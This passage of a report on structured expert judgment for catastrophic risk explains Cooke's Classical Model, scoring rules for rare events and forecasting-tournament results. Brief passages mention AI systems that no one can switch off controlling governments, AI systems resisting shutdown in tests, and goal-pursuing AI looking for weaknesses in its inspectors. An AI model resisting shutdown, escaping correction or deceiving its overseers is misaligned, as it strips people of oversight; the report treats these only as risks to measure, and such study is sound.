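| Pandemics | "an infectious disease that spreads between people", with separate answers for natural and engineered diseases | A pathogen that AI designed and people released counts here; one that an AI system released without a person's decision doesn't | Number of epidemics with over 200,000 deaths; share of those that kill a tenth; for engineered diseases, chance of a release and share of releases that kill a tenth |
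| AI | "the actions of an AI system, where no person decided to cause the deaths" | A pathogen or weapon that the system uses by itself counts here; people using AI to kill, or acting on its false alarm, don't | Chance of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030; risk in each case |

Respondents also give a figure for all other causes, including a nuclear war that people start. For AI only, they also estimate the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI systems that no group of people can correct or switch off will have controlled most of the world's governments and armed forces for at least ten years.

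## Testing experts on questions with known answers

With a shared template, experts all answer the same question, but readers still don't know whose answer to believe. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, designed the Classical Model to settle that by testing the experts on seed questions, which have known answers. The name comes from classical statistics, because the model treats each expert as a hypothesis and measures how well the data support it. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred panels that have used the method, on subjects from volcanoes to investment banking.

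### Scoring the experts

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% **quantiles**. Suppose a seed question asks how many laboratory infections a national register recorded last year, and an expert answers 20, 60 and 200. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 20, an even chance that it is below 60, and a 5% chance that it is above 200. Her answers divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many seed questions, the true values should fall into the bins in those proportions.

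The calibration score measures how far the results depart from them. Call the expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the shares of true values that actually fell in each bin s₁ to s₄. The relative information between the two is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

which is zero when they match exactly and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing. With N seeds, the score is

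calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p)),

where χ² is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. In words, the score is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

With 20 seeds, a perfectly calibrated expert expects bin counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose Expert A gets 2, 8, 8 and 2. Her shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044. Multiplying by 2N, which is 40, gives 1.78, and a chi-square variable is at least that large 62% of the time. Two other invented experts do worse:

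| Expert | Bin counts | 2N × I | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.78 | 0.62 |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 |
| C | 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.21 | 0.24 |

Expert B is overconfident. Eight of the 20 true values fell outside his 90% ranges, when he should have expected two. That is only four more than for Expert A, but Expert B's score is a hundred times lower. Expert C is underconfident. No true values fell outside Expert C's ranges because they were so wide, and this also lowers the score, though less severely.

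An expert could still be well calibrated and useless, by giving ranges too wide to help anyone. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the span from the lowest to the highest number anyone on the panel gave, stretch it to include the true value if necessary, and add 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of this span that an expert's four bins cover, then

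information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

averaged over the seeds. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples on a span from 0 to 100. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 40, 50 and 60 score about twice as much. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 score about the same as the second set despite their much wider range, because they pack 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

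### From scores to weights

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, provided the calibration score reaches a cut-off α. Below α, the weight is zero. With no cut-off and some assumed information scores, the three experts come out like this:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.8 | 0.496 | 86% |
| B | 0.006 | 1.6 | 0.010 | 2% |
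| C | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.072 | 12% |

Expert B gave the narrowest ranges but has almost no influence. He would need an information score of about 83 to match Expert A, but the highest among the 322 real experts whose scores Hanea and Nane plotted was 3.81. In practice, information scores only separate experts whose calibration is similar.

The organisers then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. If Expert A gives a 30% chance that some target quantity exceeds a given level, B a 1% chance and C a 50% chance, the combined figure is about 32%. The organisers can combine the experts' answers to the seed questions in the same way and score the result as they would a single expert. They choose α by trying each expert's calibration score as the cut-off and keeping the combination that scores best. Here, that means testing all three experts together, then A and C, then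 A alone.

Weighting experts by their scores can leave most of them with no influence, as it did in a study of the North American Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe. Nine specialists estimated the damage done by invasive species that arrived on ships. Their 13 seed questions asked for figures that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about 2 in a billion to 0.45. The best-calibrated expert received 65% of the weight, despite giving the least informative answers of the nine on the target questions. One colleague received the other 35%, and the remaining seven received none. The weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.93, the highest possible with 13 seed questions, while an equal-weighted average of all nine scored 0.04. The two combinations gave similar central estimates of the damage,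 but the equal-weighted ranges were about a third wider.

The method often gives most of a panel no weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, one version of it gave all the weight to a single expert. Cooke and Goossens's standard reply to clients who object, given in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008), is that the other experts' knowledge was already in the combination and adding them would only have added noise. That is reasonable for fish landings, but a panel on AI that ended with one person's probability would be much like Ord's table, except that the person would have passed a test on questions with known answers.

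The scores are also less precise than the weights make them seem. With ten seed questions, a common number, the best possible calibration score is 0.83. Hanea and Nane construct two hypothetical experts whose answers differ only in four medians. The first scores 0.83, while the second scores 0.39 even though his four medians are exactly right, because a true value equal to the median counts as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and ignoring small differences. But the weights are proportional to the score, so the first expert would get about twice the weight of the second.

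### How the experts and the weights have performed

The 33 studies took place between 2006 and March 2015, under contract to bodies such as the European Commission and the US Department of Homeland Security. Colson and Cooke scored 320 experts. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third of the 320 scored below 0.0001. A perfectly calibrated expert would fall below 0.05 only about one time in twenty, so bad luck can't explain so many low scores. These were established specialists answering questions in their own fields, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI experts to do better.

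Poor individual scores are a reason to test experts, but they don't prove that weighting experts by their results helps. In Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of the 33 studies, and the combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high. But the organisers had chosen the weights to fit those same questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the advantage would hold on new questions and suspected it would not. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised.

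Organisers can rarely check experts' estimates by waiting for the answers to the target questions, because they turn to experts when a quantity can't be observed. They later obtained these answers for two of the 45 studies up to 2006 and for none of the 33 that followed.

Cooke and Goossens report a study of Dutch office rents in which the true values of the targets later became known. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave ranges for 16 published rent indices, which served as seeds, and for the rents of 15 properties managed by an investment firm, which were the targets. On the seeds alone, the performance-weighted combination had a calibration score of 0.33 and the equal-weighted one 0.06. A year later, when the organisers added the actual rents, the scores became 0.82 and 0.005. This is encouraging, but the targets were about as similar to the seeds as targets can be.

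#### The dispute over cross-validation

Most of the evidence therefore comes from **cross-validation**, in which analysts hide some of the seed questions, work out the weights from the rest and test the combination on the hidden ones. Clemen hid one seed question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of them, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later used the same approach on more studies in two analyses. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in the first but none in the second.

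Cooke objects that hiding one seed at a time is biased against performance weights, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses come up five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so each gets half the weight and their combination gives heads 0.5. If one of the tails is hidden, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives tails only 4/5 × 0.2 + 1/5 × 0.8, or 0.32. Whichever toss is hidden, the weights favour the expert who gave its result the lower probability. Multiplied over all ten tosses, the probability the combination gives to the results is about 90 times lower than it would be with equal weights.

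The arithmetic is right, but the example depends on an even split of heads and tails. Averaged over all the sequences a fair coin could produce, hiding one toss at a time correctly estimates how well weights from nine tosses predict a tenth. That guarantee holds for scores that add up toss by toss. The Classical Model scores a whole set of answers at once, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it, but neither does the coin example. A more practical complaint is that removing a single seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more, which makes the weights erratic.

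Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and tested on the remaining 20%, averaging the results over every possible split of that size. **Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies**, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. They chose 80% partly because the weights are fairly stable when set with that many seeds. With other splits, performance weights did better in 19 to 26 studies, and the result was unlikely to be due to chance whenever at least half the seeds were used to set the weights. They also found that different researchers' programs for this kind of test gave different results from one another and from the standard software, which may explain some of the earlier conflict. Only their own program matched the software exactly.

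The advantage of performance weights was much smaller on hidden questions. Their combined score was typically 1.4 times that of equal weights, compared with 3.4 times on the questions used to set the weights. The advantage also came entirely from narrower ranges. The performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. On this evidence, someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should has no reason to prefer performance weights. Performance weights did better on central estimates in an earlier exercise by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Colson and Cooke also report. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of tests on hidden questions.

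Results vary widely between studies. In one on surgery in San Diego, performance weights looked better than equal weights when tested on all the seed questions, but did worse on hidden questions however the analysts split the set. Three of the 33 studies concerned volcanic hazards, and equal weights did better in two of them. Three studies are too few to show that performance weighting works badly for volcanoes, but its overall record isn't a reason to be confident in a particular panel.

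### Whether good scores are luck

Another way to test the method is to check whether some experts really are better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, did this by scrambling panels. For each seed question separately, they dealt out the real experts' answers at random among the same number of imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert got a mixture of different people's answers. If differences in scores are only luck, the scrambled panels should have scores similar to those of the real ones.

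The researchers scrambled the answers among each panel's experts a thousand times for each of 49 studies, the earlier 33 and 16 newer ones. In 20 of the 49, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions. Chance would produce two or three such cases. The real average is higher because some experts do well on question after question, and scrambling spreads their good answers across the panel. Luck clearly can't explain the whole pattern, although the researchers estimate that it would be enough to explain the results in about 10 of the 49 panels.

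They conclude that if luck doesn't explain the differences between experts, the experts shouldn't be weighted equally. That conclusion is too strong, because experts can differ in real and lasting ways while ten or fifteen questions remain too few to measure the differences well, and badly measured weights can do worse than equal ones. The weights were unstable in their own example, a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions with known answers. They calculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%. They accept that cross-validation supports the general method but not any particular set of weights.

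Even so, the overall record of performance weights has improved as studies have accumulated, and they now outperform equal weights on hidden questions in 42 of the 49 studies. Equal weights still have the higher average calibration score, at 0.54 compared with 0.43 for performance weights. The advantage of performance weights is greatest when the panel contains at least one very well-calibrated expert and modest otherwise.

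In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) analysed 6,761 forecasts and found that results varied more from question to question than from expert to expert. Experts on the same panel face the same questions, so this doesn't affect comparisons within a panel, but it makes comparisons between panels risky. If volcanologists scored 0.5 and AI researchers 0.01, the AI seed questions may have been harder. Nane and Cooke also found that weighting experts by a different score, which measures how far a forecast's whole distribution lies from the true value, is competitive with the Classical Model's weighting. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) compared five measures on data from 49 studies and found that they behave differently. An organiser who picks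 the score after seeing the answers could therefore influence the result.

Clemen also asked whether the method rewards honest answers to each question. Cooke proved that it does, but only in the long run, over a large set of questions. With ten seed questions, an expert who knew only the rough size of each answer could get the maximum score of 0.83 by cheating. He would give one range that was obviously too high and one that was obviously too low. For the other eight questions he would give enormous ranges, four with the median near the top and four with it near the bottom. An interviewer who asked for his reasons would probably notice, but he would not be caught if he answered on an online form.

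### What the method takes for granted

The most important assumption is that people who do well on the seeds will do well on the targets. Cooke and Goossens say that if nobody can find seeds that pass as relevant, the organisers should give up on performance weights. An early study found that scores on general-knowledge questions, such as the population of a city, don't predict scores in an expert's own field. Questions in the right field can also fail if they test knowledge that the experts don't have. For a study of space debris, the seeds were the number of tracked fragments added to orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers varied almost at random.

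A Dutch study of flood defences is closer to the problem of judging the probability of catastrophes. Its seed questions were about water levels about two metres above normal, while its target questions were about levels more than three and a half metres above normal, where there were no measurements. An expert who judges ordinary floods well may also judge extreme ones well, but only if extreme floods behave the same way, and the seed questions can't test whether they do.

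Forecasters can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In another Dutch study, traders estimated each evening where the Amsterdam stock exchange would open the next day. Their calibration was nearly perfect, but their predictions were no better than a prediction based on past averages. They knew how much prices usually move overnight, which is enough to give accurate ranges. An AI forecaster could likewise score well by having a sense of how much technology trends usually vary, without knowing anything about what makes AI dangerous.

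The calibration formula also treats each seed as a separate trial. Suppose 20 questions about AI all depend on how fast the field advances, and it advances faster than an expert's best guess. Every true value might then lie above her median, with bin counts of 0, 0, 18 and 2. Her score would be about 4 in a million, even though she misjudged only the speed of progress and had given even odds that it would be faster than her best guess. The flood study used 47 seeds but scored them as if there were ten, partly because many of the answers were related. Correcting for related answers in AI might leave the equivalent of very few seeds.

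Finally, there has to be some expertise to measure. Cooke and Goossens restrict the method to quantities that someone could measure in principle, which rules out questions about the habits of a god. One quantity they allow is how poisonous a new chemical is to people, which experts can estimate using tests on other species. Colson and Cooke cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist at all where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. Asteroid impacts easily meet both conditions. Engineered pandemics and AI are more doubtful cases because they depend so much on human choices.

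### Why extinction doesn't fit

The method needs a quantity that can take many values, and extinction either happens or doesn't. Experts could be asked for the three quantiles of a value that is 1 if extinction happens by 2100 and 0 if it doesn't, but their answers would leave out almost everything that the surveys try to measure. Experts who give extinction a 3% chance or a one-in-a-billion chance must both answer 0, 0 and 0, because each thinks there is more than a 95% chance that the value is 0. Experts who give it a 12% chance or a 40% chance must both answer 0, 0 and 1.

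Cooke's original work included a version for yes-or-no events. Experts sort many events into groups by probability, such as 10% likely or 20% likely, and the analysts check how many in each group happen. Hanea and Nane report that few studies have used this version, that the standard software doesn't include it, and that it needs many more seed questions. Rare events require even more. Suppose an expert gives each of ten events a 2% chance and none of them happens. That would be the most likely result if he were right, but it would also happen 35% of the time if the true chance were 10%. Analysts would need 29 such events, none of which happened, to reject a 10% chance at the usual 5% significance level.

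Organisers also cannot simply score experts on their quantile estimates and use those scores to weight their probabilities of extinction. Hanea and Nane argue that seed questions should have exactly the same form as the target questions, because there is no evidence that skill at one kind of task carries over to another.

#### Asking for a yearly rate

One alternative is to ask experts how often an event happens, which suits natural hazards well. The number of super-eruptions per 100,000 years is a real quantity with many possible values, so an expert can give quantiles for it, and geologists keep improving their count. Analysts can then convert the rate into a probability for any period.

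For an AI catastrophe, the same step moves the difficulty to the analysts, who must decide how to spread an expert's belief between her quantiles and a little beyond them. Suppose her three quantiles for the yearly rate are 1 in 100,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100. At the median rate, the chance of a catastrophe in the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is about 1.5%. But she considers much higher rates possible, so her overall probability is an average over all of them. Spreading her belief evenly within each interval, with the standard 10% extension of the span, gives about 17%. Spreading it evenly on a logarithmic scale gives about 10%.

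Hanea and Nane suggest using the logarithmic scale when a panel's answers span more than four powers of ten. This expert's answers span three, so if her colleagues' answers stayed within that range, her probability would be 17%. If one colleague gave a much lower or higher figure, the rule might select the logarithmic scale and reduce her probability considerably, even though her own answers were the same.

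Nearly all of the expert's 10% probability comes from the upper half of her range, and about a third comes from the top twentieth, which seed questions test least. On 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert expects one true value above her 95% quantile, and the score treats a value a tenth above that quantile the same as one a thousand times higher. This does little harm for most uses, but the probability of a catastrophe depends largely on the far end of the range. That dependence also makes it more worrying that weighting experts by performance gives narrower ranges with worse calibration on hidden questions.

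A constant yearly rate describes AI risk poorly, and nobody could observe the true rate. Nobody can check a range around a probability either, because no later measurement can show whether the probability was inside it.

#### Asking about the links of a chain

Organisers can instead divide the path to a catastrophe into steps, as Carlsmith did, and ask experts about each one. Some steps involve ordinary quantities. For an engineered pandemic, these might include the number of accidental laboratory releases in a year and the share that infect anyone outside. For AI, they might include the number of power companies that let an AI system run equipment without supervision by 2035. Experts can give quantiles for these quantities, and comparable seed questions probably exist. Organisers can also ask each expert only about their own field. Some of the answers will become known within a few years,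 so organisers could then properly test the experts' weights.

Testing experts this way doesn't help with the later steps. Whether AI systems with that much control would turn it against people is a yes-or-no question with no comparable cases, and much of the dispute between the XPT's two groups concerned steps like this. Testing experts on the early steps would reduce the uncertainty in the combined probability, but it wouldn't improve the weakest estimate that goes into it.

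Errors also multiply along a chain of probabilities. If an expert overstates each of five probabilities by half, their product is 7.6 times too high. If errors of that size were independent, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2.5. The total error therefore depends on how the individual errors are related, and the steps themselves may be related too.

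Cooke and Goossens describe dependence, or how quantities vary together, as perhaps the greatest unsolved problem in the field. Experts who score well on the separate steps may be no better at judging the dependence between them. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies that tested the same experts on both single quantities and dependence, and the experts who did better on single quantities tended to do worse on dependence.

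## Finding calibration questions for events that have never happened

Seed questions can test experts on the early, ordinary steps towards a catastrophe, but not on the rare steps that matter most. To test those directly, organisers would have to check whether events an expert calls "1 in 1,000" happen about that often. No AI catastrophe has happened, so they would have to use the expert's forecasts of other rare events, and they would need a great many of them.

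### How many questions it takes

Suppose an expert gives the same small probability to n unrelated events and none of them happens. If the true chance of each was p, the probability that none would happen is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest chance compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, is found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p this gives −ln 0.05 ÷ n, or **about 3/n**. Supporting "1 in 1,000" therefore takes about 3,000 questions without an event, whereas the XPT asked 172 questions in all. The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI would take about 800, and Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids about three million.

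Even 3,000 questions are probably too few, because an expert whose "1 in 1,000" is exactly right should expect three events in that many questions and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. With three events, the upper bound on the true rate rises to about 1 in 390. The calculation also assumes the events are unrelated, but 3,000 questions about AI would mostly depend on the same few trends.

Telling two low-probability forecasts apart is harder still. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, imagine 10,000 map cells. One forecast gives every cell a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and the other gives 1 in 3,000, so the first implies ten earthquakes and the second three or four. Their test ranks the first forecast higher only if more than 12 earthquakes happen, and the second only if fewer than two do. Even if the first forecast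 is exactly right, more than 12 will happen only about a fifth of the time, so 10,000 questions would usually not show which forecast is better.

### Scoring rare events

Organisers can still score each answer as it comes in, even when there are too few to support a conclusion. A scoring rule is **proper** if a forecaster gets the best average score by stating what she believes. The two most common proper rules are the Brier score and the log score, both written here so that lower is better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (some authors double it). The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

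The table compares a forecast of 2%, roughly the superforecasters' XPT median for a catastrophe caused by AI, with a forecast of 0.05%, roughly their median for one from natural causes other than pathogens.

| Score and outcome | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 0.05% | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, no event | 0.0004 | 0.00000025 | 0.0004 to the lower forecast |
| Brier, event | 0.9604 | 0.9990 | 0.0386 to the higher forecast |
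| Log, no event | 0.0202 | 0.0005 | 0.0197 to the lower forecast |
| Log, event | 3.91 | 7.60 | 3.69 to the higher forecast |

Suppose one forecast gives every question a 0.05% probability and another gives 2%. As long as no event happens, the 0.05% forecast gets the better Brier and log scores, even if 2% is closer to the truth. A single event cancels the advantage built up over about 97 questions without an event under the Brier score, and about 187 under the log score. The two rules can therefore rank the forecasts differently. If the event happens on 0.8% of questions, the 0.05% forecast, which is sixteen times too low, gets the better Brier score, while the 2% forecast, which is two and a half times too high, gets the better log score.

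The Brier score has this fault because it measures absolute differences, and all small probabilities are close together in absolute terms. Serafini and colleagues point out that it rates a forecast of zero better than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Ordinary questions also affect the average score much more than questions about rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has to guess at the coin flips improves the average score only from 0.149 to 0.125. With a 1% base rate, perfect foresight of the rare events would improve the score less per question than knowing which of the "coin flips" are really 40% and which 60%.

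Several writers therefore recommend the log score for rare events. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) prefers it for forecasts of drought in Britain. However, an expert who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later score can offset, and some XPT participants did enter exactly zero. Announcing a minimum allowed probability in advance, such as 1 in 10 million, limits the worst penalty to about 16.

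The log score also penalizes underestimates of rare risks less than its reputation suggests. Suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Compared with a forecaster who gives the true chance, one who always says 1 in 100 loses about five times as many extra points on average as one who always says 1 in 10,000, because she loses a little more on every question where the event doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, she loses 100 times as many.

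In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) reject some researchers' proposal to punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because it would give forecasters a reason to exaggerate. They want forecasters to give honest probabilities first, and policymakers to then decide how much caution to apply. They are right about the order, because it is easier to add caution to an honest estimate than to remove it from a slanted one.

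Ranking forecasters by what they win from one another can also distort their answers. Seismologists have used a gambling score in which forecasters stake their probabilities and split the pot according to the outcome. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is improper with three or more forecasts, because when the other forecasts are too high, one that is too low can score better on average than one that is exactly right.

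### The nearest real test

The best evidence on the people who actually gave AI risk estimates comes from the XPT's short-range questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

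| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Counted as a single event, they are about three times as likely under the experts' figures as under the superforecasters'. If the four events were unrelated, that factor would be about 65, which would be strong evidence in the experts' favour.

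The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Experts' enthusiasm for a technology could explain why they did better where progress was fast and worse where it was slow.

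The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations above the least accurate, and the difference was not significant. Members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so the questions did separate informed people from uninformed ones. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* found surprisingly few earlier studies of this kind, but in the best of them forecasters and health professionals also performed about equally well.

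Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This is a serious limitation here because the no-change rule would give every unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero and would score well every year until one happened.

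The institute also looked for a link between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, but all the correlations were close to zero. If the most accurate people had clearly favoured high or low estimates of AI risk, that would have been some reason to lean their way, but they did not.

The result makes a strong link between forecasting skill and a person's view of AI risk unlikely, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest one. Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, and half the variation in scores on the 38 questions is luck. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.21 on average. A study of 169 people would detect it about four times in five, and a comparison within one group of 80 only about half the time. The test also couldn't give anyone credit for foreseeing a large disaster, because none of the 38 questions involved one that actually occurred.

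The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Other questions cover the use of nuclear weapons and international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

### What different seeds can test

**AI benchmarks** are the easiest source of AI seed questions. The questions resolve quickly, leave little room for argument, and test whether someone can judge the pace of progress. That matters because LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe a much higher probability if progress is rapid. But skill at predicting benchmark scores only helps someone predict when powerful systems will arrive, not whether they would harm people.

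**Counts of AI incidents** seem closer to the subject, since they concern harm. However, the number in any database depends on what journalists notice and what the compilers choose to include, so forecasting it well may mainly require predicting the compilers' choices. Ambiguous cases are a particular problem for questions about rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that a proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest forecasts when some questions are resolved wrongly. If the true chance of an event is 0.05% but the organisers misjudge 1% of outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is about 1.05%, which is twenty-one times too high. Incident counts are a reasonable starting point for questions about broad quantities, such as the number of deaths a court or regulator attributes to AI next year, but a poor one for questions about tiny probabilities.

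Near-misses are more common than disasters, but they are useful only if we know how many occur for each disaster. For asteroids, we can calculate this ratio. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so, ignoring Earth's gravity, roughly 60², or 3,600, objects pass closer than the Moon for every one that hits. No such ratio exists for AI systems that resist shutdown in a test. An expert who accurately predicts how often systems resist shutdown has shown a relevant understanding of how they behave, but she could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how often such resistance leads to mass death.

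**Questions about older technologies** can test whether people can judge how often a complicated system fails before it has a long history. In the best-known example, NASA managers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight before the loss of Challenger in 1986, while some engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A calibration question about the shuttle would have shown whose judgment to trust, but only if organisers had asked it before the answer was known. Most specialists now know how the famous cases turned out, so organisers need obscure ones, such as failure rates for a type of dam or chemical plant. Skill at these questions plausibly carries over to accidents with AI, but much less to AI systems that pursue goals of their own, because those systems, unlike dams, may look for weaknesses in the people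 inspecting them.

#### Rare events in other fields

Earthquakes and simulated worlds can supply thousands of rare events for calibration questions, which AI itself cannot. Seismologists already test forecasts this way, dividing a region into small cells and comparing each forecast with what happens. Such questions test whether an expert can handle small probabilities at all, but not whether she understands AI.

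Simulated worlds have a further advantage, because organisers can replay them to find the true probability of each event. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim*, using an open-source version of the game SimCity. They paused 15 cities at two dates, gave 24 language models a written report on each, and asked them how likely various events were over the following three to ten years. They found the answers by replaying each city 1,000 times from the same point.

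On 940 questions about events with a true chance of at most 5%, all 24 models gave forecasts that were too high. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. More capable models overestimated by less. 17 of the models had beaten a simple base rate on ordinary questions about the same cities, so skill at ordinary probabilities didn't guarantee skill at small ones.

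In a second game, FreeCiv, the models again overestimated the probability of rare events. But when Lee and colleagues asked for quantiles of quantities such as a civilisation's size, the models set the upper quantiles too low. In the longest-range forecasts, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile, when at most 25% should have. This suggests that a single correction wouldn't work for both kinds of question, and it supports Hanea and Nane's advice that seed questions should have the same form as the target questions.

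This evidence is all about language models, and human experts may err differently. But it shows that organisers can build the test, and there is some sign that the results carry over to real events. Lee and colleagues also found upper quantiles that were too low in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. Forecasting skill may carry over less easily than this fault. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want to use simulated worlds to train forecasters on probabilities below 1%, but they concede that a century of research has found little transfer of training even between similar tasks.

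#### Rare behaviour in AI models

One rare event involving AI is a model doing something dangerous after release that it never did in testing. A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before millions of people use it, and needs to know how often this will happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates that frequency from the ten test requests most likely to produce the bad behaviour. It fits a straight line relating how extreme these requests are to how rare they are, and extends the line to much larger numbers of requests. The forecasts were often accurate, although relying on ten results makes them sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

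Experts could make the same kind of forecast, and organisers could check it within weeks by running the model millions of times. This candidate comes closest to testing judgment of rare events and knowledge of AI together, but it covers only the first step towards a catastrophe. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million, we still know little about whether anyone will act on it or whether the damage will spread.

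#### Natural-hazard rates

For asteroids and volcanoes, organisers can ask about the physical record. For example, they might ask volcanologists how many large sulphate spikes a new ice core will contain, before the laboratory publishes its count. Answering this takes almost exactly the same skill as estimating how often eruptions occur. But it doesn't show whether experts can predict famine, and their skill with ice cores is no reason to trust their forecasts about AI.

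A panel might therefore have excellent scores for its asteroid specialists and weak, indirect ones for its AI specialists. Organisers shouldn't treat these scores as equivalent just because the same formula produced them. Using generalists, who could each answer every seed question, may not solve this problem. Jackson and colleagues call it an open question whether superforecasters can usefully judge even one step of an AI risk model, such as how much a given ability helps at one stage of a cyberattack.

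### Predicting other forecasters

When the answer won't be known in time, organisers can score people on **intersubjective accuracy**, meaning how well they predict what other forecasters say. The XPT used one form of this, reciprocal scoring, for its long-range questions. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain the reasoning with an example in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write zero without thinking, or all write 100 million after a quick search. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, and believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, their best strategy is to work carefully too.

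To test this, they asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group could win $100 for being closest to the real outcomes, another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew that prizes would be drawn at random.

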